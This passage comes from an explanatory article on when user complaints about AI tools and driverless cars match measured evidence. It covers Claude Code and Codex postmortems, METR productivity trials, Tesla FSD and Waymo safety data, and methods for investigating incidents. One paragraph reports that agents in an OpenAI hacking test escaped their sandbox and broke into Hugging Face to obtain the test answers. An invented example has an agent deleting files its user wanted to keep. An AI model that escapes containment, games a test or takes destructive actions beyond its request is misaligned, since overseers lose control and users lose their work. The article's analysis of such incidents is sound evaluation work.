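|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long Claude reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent |
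| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic again found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. The changes affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

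The tests had detected the effect of the first change, showing slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort. Anthropic judged that users would accept this trade-off. It announced the new default to them in the product, but most people left the setting alone and many complained. Their complaints corrected Anthropic's judgment about what mattered to users, a question that tests of coding ability could not have settled.

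The second change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews by people and software missed the bug, as did several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from staff, who were often using a different version from the public one. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

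Anthropic tested the instruction to write less for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, it removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction to write less in place, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Because the drop appeared in both models, it is less likely to be a chance result from a large set of tests.

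A drop of 3 percentage points in an agent's pass rate is easy to miss. Suppose the agent passes 350 of 500 tasks before a change and 335 afterwards. If the two runs used different tasks, chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about 15% of the time.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving both versions the same tasks and counting only the tasks where their results differ. In this example, 33 tasks might go from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass. If the change were harmless, a switch in either direction would be equally likely, and 33 or more of the 51 would go from pass to fail only about 2.5% of the time. With enough tasks, the method detected drops as small as 0.3%. But the paper also cites research in which changes that shouldn't have affected accuracy shifted reasoning models' scores by up to 9%, so a developer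 can't treat every small drop as a fault.

No user could have noticed a 3% drop by counting failures. Someone who gives an agent 50 tasks a month and sees 15 fail would see 16 or 17 fail after the drop. The instruction also took effect more than a month after the complaints began and lasted only four days, so it can't explain most of them.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are the agent's requests to take actions such as reading a file or running a command. She found that Claude was reasoning less and had become quicker to edit code without first studying it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* notes that the postmortem doesn't confirm all her claims, but that the symptoms she reported closely match the causes Anthropic identified. Because she used logs, her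 analysis didn't rely on memory, though it couldn't establish how typical those sessions were of Claude Code's users.

InfoQ also describes a Reddit user who said that the instruction to be brief was still there after Anthropic claimed to have removed it. He wrote a script to counteract it and got better results, which InfoQ takes as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. This is much weaker evidence than Laurenzo's analysis, because the user knew when his script was running and expected it to help.

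Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. Some users suspected that it had cut back Claude's reasoning to save money and was claiming the aim was to reduce waiting. The company had deliberately reduced the default amount of reasoning, knowing that this would lower quality somewhat, so it and its critics disagree partly about motive. Users had good evidence that Claude was reasoning less, but that evidence couldn't establish why Anthropic had made the change.

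Anthropic published the postmortem on 23 April, about seven weeks after the first change. A software executive criticised the delay in LeadDev, and some users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent. It has since promised to have more staff use the public version, to test every change to Claude's instructions on a broad set of evaluations, and to release risky changes gradually.

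### Complaints without a measured decline

OpenAI received a similar wave of complaints about Codex, its coding agent, after releasing a new model for it in September 2025. One user in the forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading* called it "almost unusable even for the smallest tasks". OpenAI's usage figures and its staff's experience showed no obvious problem, but the company assigned a team to spend a week looking for one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports the results.

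The team made it easier for users to submit feedback and traced problem conversations to the exact hardware that handled them. It also moved all OpenAI staff to the public setup and tested every recent version of the Codex program. It found no large fault that could explain a steady decline.

OpenAI did find several small problems with Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made Codex switch languages in the middle of a sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also became less accurate after repeatedly summarising a long conversation to save space, which was happening in more sessions. Users had also been connecting Codex to more outside tools, and OpenAI's tests favoured simpler setups, so some people may have got worse results because they were using Codex differently.

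Users also reported that tasks were taking longer, although OpenAI had measured faster response times. In a few of the conversations users submitted, the agent was retrying tasks and allowing more time on each attempt. So these users could have been right about their own tasks even though the service was faster overall.

The investigation is reasonable evidence against a general decline as severe as the angriest posts described, but it doesn't prove there was no larger fault. Anthropic's first checks in 2026 also found nothing, and by the rule of three, even a perfect run of tests can't exclude a rare failure.

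Complaints can also increase because people expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and learn the models' names only after voting. Visitors can prefer one answer, call it a tie or say both are bad. The researchers analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

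For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes in both the earlier and later parts of the period. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, with an average of about five months between the early and late votes. If thumbs-down ratings follow the same pattern, a developer could see them increase by half without changing anything.

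In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, voters who preferred one answer chose the stronger model's as often at the end of the year as at the beginning, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the rise. Chen and colleagues also found the rise when they compared the same voters over time, so the arrival of new voters doesn't fully explain it either. Newcomers were also harsher, from their first recorded vote. This fits the researchers' explanation that better models elsewhere raise people's standards, even for a product that stays the same.

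People might instead have been asking harder questions. Adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts only reduced the monthly rise from 1.71 to 1.63 points, and the rise was still 1.30 points for easy questions in English. But the data didn't include the prompts, so questions may have become harder in ways the labels missed. The researchers also identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

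A sudden increase in complaints isn't necessarily a sign of a fault, even though bugs often arrive suddenly and users' standards seem to rise gradually. In the Arena data, the number of daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 in the second week of August 2024 and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped, although the models under study were supposedly unchanged. A new group of visitors may have been harder to please.

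More recent complaints concern Google's Gemini. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports a poll by the website Android Authority with more than 1,200 votes. Over 60% of voters said Gemini had got worse in recent months, or just under 65% if people who don't use it are excluded. Readers chose whether to vote, and those annoyed with Gemini had more reason to. The poll shows that many people are dissatisfied, but they could have given the same answers if their standards had risen and Gemini had not got worse.

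### Which investigations become public

The three postmortems show that users can be right when a developer's tests look normal, but not how often this happens, because companies rarely publish a postmortem when they find nothing wrong. If a company investigated ten waves of complaints, found a fault in three and wrote about only those three, its published record would make users look right every time. OpenAI's report on Codex is an exception, though the team still had several fixes to announce.

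Selection can also hide cases in which users were right, because a company may fail to find a fault or may fix it without a detailed explanation. Aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that in May 2026 the head of Codex acknowledged on X that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse over the previous 48 hours, and it contrasts his post with Anthropic's formal postmortem. In the first notice in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), dated 27 October, OpenAI said only that it was investigating a potential issue.

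Independent tests that run every day would avoid some of this selection, because they produce a result whether or not anyone complains. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gives leading models about a hundred everyday tasks a day, for less than $50 a run. During a trial from 20 to 28 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's performance appeared to get worse. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release.

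The timing is suggestive, but nine days of results from a hundred tasks are weak evidence. During two weeks of testing in August, scores varied so much from day to day that the order of the top three models changed frequently. A test this small could probably confirm a severe decline, but it would be hard to use it to distinguish a 3% drop like the one in Claude Code from normal daily variation.

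## Coding tools and cars: users' accounts against measured results

Users could see that ChatGPT had started flattering them and that Claude Code kept forgetting things. They are less able to judge how much time a coding tool saves them or how likely a car is to crash. Researchers have measured both, so we can compare what users sincerely believe with the measured results.

### A trial of coding tools in 2025

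*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that job.

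The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Afterwards, they estimated how much time AI had saved them. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| | Effect of AI on time per job |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less |
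| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
| Programmers' prediction beforehand | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers thought they had needed about 80 minutes with it, but they actually needed about 119. The confidence interval for the measured effect is wide, from 2% to 39% more time, but even the lower end is far from a 20% saving.

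The programmers' predictions for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't generally bad at judging time. They also recorded the actual times themselves. They therefore probably knew how long they had worked with AI, but misjudged how long the same job would have taken without it. Nobody could observe that, because each programmer did each job only once.

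Even with careful records, a programmer couldn't have told a 19% slowdown from a 20% saving. On average, each programmer did eight or nine jobs with AI and seven without. The confidence interval from all 246 jobs was 37 percentage points wide, and an interval from one programmer's jobs would be roughly four times wider.

Screen recordings showed that when programmers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, checking the AI's output, waiting and doing nothing visible. This might help explain why AI felt faster. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work could feel quicker, although the trial didn't test this.

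Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other kinds of programming. The participants knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects were old and complicated. The models are also far behind today's, so the trial is poor evidence of whether current tools save time. It is better evidence of how well programmers judge their own speed, since someone with a newer tool still can't see how long the job would have taken without it. But the trial had only 16 participants, so we shouldn't assume that users always err by 40 points, or always in AI's favour.

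### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

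METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. An increasing share of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to refuse.

Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said in surveys that they had held back some of their jobs from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another didn't complete any of the jobs for which the coin flip had ruled out AI.

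Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take 10 hours by hand, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. Using AI for all ten would cut the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the programmer keeps the two best jobs out of the trial to be sure of using AI on them, the researchers will measure a saving of 10% on the other eight.

Enthusiasts are therefore probably over-represented among people who post about coding tools and under-represented in METR's second trial. Newer ways of working also made time harder to measure, because some programmers did other tasks while an agent worked and found it difficult to say how long each task had taken.

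METR thinks AI was probably saving programmers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It is considering several new study designs. Giving everyone a fixed set of tasks would stop people from holding tasks back. Letting some people use AI for every task and others for none would also prevent this, but even more people might refuse to join.

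Many of the other recent figures are self-reports. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and O'Reilly reports that they estimated a 50% productivity gain. They also said each engineer was submitting more changes to the company's code per day. Becker and colleagues caution that such counts can rise simply because people split their work into smaller pieces.

VibecodedThis' *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* reproduces a METR chart from early 2026, in which technical workers estimate that AI makes their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. Recent agents are much more capable, so large gains are plausible, but these workers were comparing their work with what they imagined it would be without AI. The article also claims that METR's second trial "never happened" because programmers wouldn't join. In fact, the trial recruited 57 people but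 had trouble with selection.

### The stories Tesla shared

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD). It can steer, brake and navigate, but a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. On 14 May 2024, Gregory Magno of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, emailed Tesla about seven posts the company had shared on X. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) includes the email.

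One post described an owner who had a heart attack and used Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) to travel 13 miles to an emergency room. Tesla shared it, commenting that FSD had "helped owner get to the hospital when he needed immediate medical attention". Another post showed a 50-minute drive home from a sporting event. Commenters had suggested that FSD would help drinkers get home safely, and Tesla's post gave the price, "$99 / month".

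In the most popular post, with 50.3 million views, a driver kept his hands off the wheel except to respond to a warning, and praised being able to sit back. In another, a driver wondered why his car wasn't moving at a green light until somebody "zoomed by" in front of it.

Magno objected that the posts conflicted with Tesla's own instructions to drivers. He thought they might encourage people to see FSD as a chauffeur or a "robotaxi", and asked Tesla to revisit its communications. He didn't dispute that the events had happened. The man with the heart attack may well have reached the hospital sooner because of FSD, but his is only one drive that ended well, and a person having a heart attack can't be relied on to take over if the system makes a mistake.

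Tesla had told NHTSA in April that it warned drivers in the owner's manual, on the car's display and in a YouTube video that the car was not autonomous and that they had to stay vigilant. The video had 212,500 views, while the seven posts had about 74 million in total, roughly 350 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair to Tesla, because the car also displays warnings, but it supports Magno's point that social media reach more people than manuals do.

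The email became public that November. Bloomberg's *Tesla Was Told to Temper Robotaxi Fervor Months Before US Probe* (2024) reports that Tesla didn't respond to a request for comment on it. *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* (Krisher, 2024) also mentions a video on Tesla's website stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

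NHTSA had begun investigating FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, months before Tesla shared any of the seven posts, and NHTSA did not claim in its letter that the posts caused the other three.

By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). According to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA moved its investigation to a more advanced stage, which covers more than 3 million cars, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. In July, NHTSA was still requesting information from Tesla.

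NHTSA's concern about Tesla's messages continued in 2025, when Topka, who directs its defects office, questioned the company about a feature that appeared to recommend FSD to drowsy drivers. She worried that it would encourage overreliance, and cited a public statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

NHTSA also uses drivers' stories as leads. When it opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD in October 2025, it cited reviews and test drives from MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the evidence at that stage was 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. A year later, the agency received a petition that alleged Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones and linked to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) opens a review of whether to investigate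 but makes no finding yet.

### Thousands of miles without a crash

An owner who has driven 10,000 miles with FSD and never crashed may sincerely recommend it as safe. But serious crashes are so rare that she would probably have had the same experience in a much more dangerous car.

According to estimates published by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, human drivers on ordinary streets in the cities it serves have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and 0.21 crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. If crashes happen independently at these rates, we can calculate the chance of driving 10,000 miles without one.

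| | No injury crash | No serious or fatal crash |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as the average human driver | 96% | 99.8% |
| Ten times as dangerous | 69% | 98% |

Her record is therefore weak evidence about injury crashes in general and almost no evidence about serious crashes. By the rule of three, she would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that the car has no more of them than human drivers do, which would take about 1,400 years at 10,000 miles a year.

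Collecting many such testimonials wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose 100,000 people each drive 10,000 miles in a car that is ten times as dangerous as an average human driver. They will have about 2,100 serious crashes in total, but about 98,000 people will have none and can truthfully say so.

An owner's crash record with FSD also reflects the car and the supervising driver together. An owner who has prevented six crashes by grabbing the wheel has a clean record, but the car alone would not have had one. Her account of those six interventions is more useful than her clean record, because interventions are common enough for one person to observe.

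Many uneventful miles can also make a driver worse at supervising the car. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that monotony can cause attention to lapse, and that many drivers trust partial automation too much. An owner's trust could therefore increase while she becomes less able to catch the car's mistakes.

### Waymo's incidents and its average

Waymo's cars have no human driver to prevent crashes, although staff can advise the cars remotely. In one widely reported incident, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. In another, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev, a Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin for about two minutes during a mass shooting.

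Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas, through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Its rates imply about 180 injury crashes, compared with roughly 1,020 for humans. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. Even so, the news could report one of the 180 crashes every week for more than three years.

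The comparison group is human drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and excludes freeways. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%, so the adjustment doesn't explain most of the difference.

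Part of the advantage comes from cars driving with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. But Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, a measure that doesn't depend on passengers. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. The cities get little snow, so the results may not hold in snowy ones.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

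That agrees closely with Waymo's overall figure, but the two analyses differ over San Francisco. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there. The IIHS data imply 76% fewer, based on only five Waymo crashes, and the reduction for crashes of all severities was just 35%.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing Waymo's cars with different groups of human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets it uses, while the IIHS researchers calculated 1.27 for a wider region that includes Oakland and surrounding areas. Waymo's comparison is closer to the conditions its cars face but requires more adjustments. Its cars have a lower injury crash rate than the human drivers in both comparisons, which is reassuring, though both studies rely on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash reports.

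### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a viral clip of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

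The department called the driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo complied and also paused freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides, including Phoenix and Miami.

Waymo's 82% figure could not have shown this problem, because the analysis covers only ordinary streets. Even an average that included freeways might not have shown it, because a car that endangers workers by driving into a closed lane, or that blocks an ambulance, doesn't add to the crash statistics unless it hits something.

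These incidents were stronger evidence than a single strange mistake because they were repeated. Waymo had faced a restriction and taken corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May, so the November incidents were evidence that those steps hadn't worked.

It was reasonable to generalise from these cars to the rest of the fleet because they all use the same driving software, much like chatbots that run on the same model. But the incidents don't show that Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers on freeways overall. Showing that would require a freeway crash rate, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison.

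It is also hard to say how such incidents affect public trust. Teoh and colleagues write that two infamous crashes reduced public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a car from Cruise, a rival of Waymo, later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. But they support their claim with official documents about the crashes, not surveys of the public.

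A programme can close because regulators or investors lose patience, whatever the public thinks. Surveys before and after a crash could measure a change in trust, although other news in the same months might have caused it. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of a state road-safety association says that "we have expected autonomous vehicles (AVs) to be flawless", which may be true but is one official's impression.

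### The limits of crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which automation was in use within 30 seconds of impact. The reports are public, but simply counting them can mislead. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records of cars designed to drive themselves described only 977 separate incidents. They excluded incidents that weren't really crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving, which left 736. They thought a reasonable person might have reported 159 of these to the police. Treating all 1,692 records as crashes of that kind would exaggerate their number about tenfold.

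Similar problems affect counts of Tesla crashes. NHTSA examined 956 crashes in its review of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. It excluded 377 from its analysis because the cause was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the crash was unrelated to Autopilot.

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect. Waymo's cars have sensors that can record even light contact, and the company has strong business reasons to report everything. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes some may have gone unreported as a result. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 seven months later. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes and a third of those with injuries. Better detection can make a safety record look worse, as it can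 with AI companies' counts of banned accounts.

Companies have to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive, and IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Waymo had 488 of the 736 reported crashes, and Zoox, a smaller competitor, had 53. Without Zoox's mileage, we can't tell which company's cars crash more per mile.

NHTSA can request mileage data during an investigation, as it did with Tesla in 2024. But even a crash rate for FSD wouldn't be directly comparable with Waymo's, because a human supervises FSD and can choose to use it mainly on easy roads.

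Comparisons over time are also harder because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in June 2025, so the count could fall without any improvement in safety. Companies can also redact their reports. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from the federal records of those crashes when so much is redacted. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to limit redactions and to require companies to report mileage monthly, by location and by whether a human was supervising.

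## How evaluators can use anecdotes without being misled

NHTSA can order carmakers to report crashes and hand over data. Most people who evaluate AI systems have no such power, and often start with an angry user's post. With some work, they can go from such a post to calculating a failure rate, or at least find out what data that would require.

Suppose a translator called Ruth posts that an AI agent has "wiped out six years of work" after she asked it to free some space on her computer. She attaches one screenshot. An evaluator at the company that makes the agent sees the post that afternoon. (Ruth, the agent and all the results below are invented.)

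### Recording and checking the report

The evaluator first collects everything a stranger would need to reproduce the event, including the agent's version and permissions, the exact wording of Ruth's request, the full log, and a list of the folder's contents before and after. He also asks how many similar jobs the agent had done for her (about 60, without trouble) and notes how the post reached him. If he saw it only because 40,000 people had shared it, he shouldn't treat it like a complaint picked at random from the support queue.

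Public databases rarely hold this much detail. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, the other large collection that accepts reports from anyone. The two shared only six data fields, and neither recorded enough to work out what caused incidents.

The evaluator's notes should separate what is in the log from what Ruth remembers. If she asked the agent why it deleted her files, the evaluator should record its answer as a possible explanation rather than a fact.

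He also needs to decide what he is counting. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a template: "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" For Ruth's case, this could become "Among sessions with the agent, in how many does it delete files the user wanted to keep, per month?" He decides before seeing the results that files restored from a backup will still count, because afterward he might choose the definition that made the agent look better.

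Next he checks whether the report is genuine. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways a shared transcript can mislead: somebody may have doctored it, exaggerated what it shows, mistaken an ordinary error for scheming, or presented an experiment as real use. They suggest contacting the poster when more certainty is needed, so the evaluator contacts Ruth, who sends him the original log. A separate record from her cloud-storage service shows 1,912 deletions from her computer within 40 seconds. The times match a command in the agent's log.

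The log also shows that Ruth had asked the agent to "remove duplicates and empty files", although she wrote that she had never told it to delete anything. The files she lost were neither duplicates nor empty, so her report needs a correction but is still valid. The storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, and she gets all of them back.

If Ruth had lost the log, the evaluator would have marked her report as unverified and still gone on to the next step. Once he can reproduce the failure, it hardly matters whether she was telling the truth.

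### Reproducing the failure

Ruth's storage service keeps most of her files online and leaves small placeholders on her disk. The evaluator suspects that the agent mistook the placeholders for empty files. When the agent deleted a placeholder, the service deleted the online file too.

The evaluator fills a folder with worthless placeholder files, sets up the same service, and decides in advance to run the agent 200 times. The agent deletes placeholders in 14 runs, or 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 11%. If he had stopped after ten runs, he would have had a 48% chance of seeing no deletions. If he had stopped at the first failure, and it had come on the third run, he would have estimated a rate of 33%.

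He then changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | Runs | Runs with unwanted deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's setup | 200 | 14 |
| All files stored on the computer, no placeholders | 200 | 0 |
| Request adds "be careful not to delete anything important" | 200 | 12 |
| Agent must show a list and wait for approval | 200 | 0 |
| A competitor's agent in Ruth's setup | 200 | 11 |

If placeholders made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 20,000 chance of all 14 deletions in the first two rows falling in the runs with placeholders. Asking the agent to be careful has no detectable effect. Making it wait for approval works in the test, though real users may approve a long list without reading it. The competitor's agent does about as badly, so people who switched products after reading Ruth's post would gain little.

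An evaluator who tries dozens of variations will by chance find a few that seem to matter, so he should repeat any surprising result with fresh runs. Repeated trials and controlled comparisons are the best-supported part of this procedure because they are standard experimental practice. But the 7% applies to his folder, and he still doesn't know how many users have one like it.

### Measuring how often it happens

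The agent ran 4 million sessions in October. The evaluator draws 20,000 of them at random, uses a script to flag any in which the agent deleted a placeholder, and reads the flagged sessions himself. In 60 of the 20,000, the agent was cleaning up a folder that contained placeholders, and in 5 of those it deleted files the user wanted to keep.

That is 1 session in 4,000. With only five failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700. The observed rate implies about 1,000 failures for the whole month, with a plausible range of 320 to 2,300. The experiment gives a similar estimate. 0.3% of sessions involved such a folder, and 7% of 0.3% of 4 million is 840.

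He could easily narrow the range by using the script to find the roughly 12,000 sessions with such folders and reading a random 1,000 of them. At the same rate, he would find about 80 failures instead of 5.

The script could also miss failures. The evaluator tests it on the 26 unwanted deletions his own company's agent made in the experiment, and it catches every one, but it could still miss up to 11% of similar cases. It would also miss deletions with other causes, so the rate of 1 in 4,000 covers only this fault.

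His published result might read: "In about 1 of every 4,000 sessions in October (5 of 20,000 sampled at random; 95% confidence interval 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700), the agent deleted cloud-stored files that users wanted to keep. In tests on folders with cloud placeholders, it did so in 7% of runs." Readers who use cloud storage need the 7% figure. For readers who keep everything on their own disk, even 1 in 4,000 is too high an estimate of this risk.

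He should also publish how many public complaints he found. If there were six, about 0.6% of the estimated failures became public, and knowing that rate would help anyone interpreting the next batch of complaints about deleted files. He should publish his results even when he finds no fault. Otherwise his record, like the developers' postmortems, will make it look as if users are always right.

### When the logs are private

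An evaluator outside the company can do everything up to the log search, but needs the company's help from there. The company could run the evaluator's script on its own random sample and send back only the counts, so that nobody outside sees a user's files. To check that the search works, the evaluator could trigger the failure from test accounts and ask whether the company found those sessions.

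He could also ask users to donate their logs. This would help him find new causes, but it would give a poor estimate of a rate, because people who have lost files have more reason to take part.

If none of this is possible, he should publish the 7% and leave the overall rate blank. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Without logs, the share of sessions with folders like Ruth's could perhaps be anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, a factor of 1,000.

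Companies that do allow access may restrict it. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that agents in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call this the first known autonomous cyber incident caused by systems not yet available to the public. OpenAI then let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate.

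According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked. Their report is therefore useful evidence of what the agents did in those 18 days, but readers can't use it to judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. Evaluators who accept terms like these should publish them with their findings.

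### Three ways to estimate from incomplete reports

Many evaluators have only user reports, with no logs or figures on how much a system is used. Drug regulators have the same problem and often use *disproportionality analysis*, which compares the mix of complaints about different products.

Suppose 30 of 200 reports about one AI product concern deleted files, compared with 40 of 1,000 reports about other products. The shares are 15% and 4%, so the ratio is 3.75. Its 95% confidence interval is about 2.4 to 5.9, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Somebody should investigate this signal, but it doesn't mean that the product deletes files 3.75 times as often, because the calculation doesn't use the number of sessions.

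The choice of comparison group can reverse the result. If 800 of the other 1,000 reports are about chatbots that can't access a user's files, all 40 deletions come from the remaining 200 reports about agents. Deletions then make up 20% of the comparison reports, and the suspect product looks slightly better than its competitors, with a ratio of 0.75.

The ratio can also rise because something else improved. If the company fixes a slow login page and 100 complaints about it disappear, deleted files will make up 30 of the remaining 100 reports. The ratio doubles to 7.5, even though files are deleted no more often than before. A viral story about deleted files would also raise the ratio by encouraging other victims to report.

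*Capture-recapture* estimates how many incidents are missing from every list. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one database has 120 incidents of a certain kind, another has 80, and 24 appear in both. The second database has found 24 of the first one's 120 incidents, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of all incidents, its 80 must come from a total of 400:

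120 × 80 ÷ 24 = 400

Together, the two lists contain 176 different incidents, which would leave 224 missing from both. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone makes any total from about 280 to 500 plausible.

The main assumption in estimating total incidents from the overlap between two lists is that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases violate this badly because they draw on the same news. Suppose newspapers covered 400 incidents, each database picked independently from those, and another 600 never made the news. The lists would look the same as if those 600 had never happened, so the estimate would be 400 when the true total was 1,000.

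Incidents may also be copied from one list to the other. When Agarwal and Nene examined the AI Incident Database, 25 of its 657 incidents had been submitted under the name of AIAAIC, the other database. Such copying makes the estimate too low, and poor matching has the opposite effect. If evaluators miss half of the 24 shared incidents because the records differ, the estimate rises to 800.

Capture-recapture would work better with largely independent lists, such as a developer's support tickets and a hospital's records. Both methods have long been used in other fields, but nobody has shown that they give accurate results for AI incidents.

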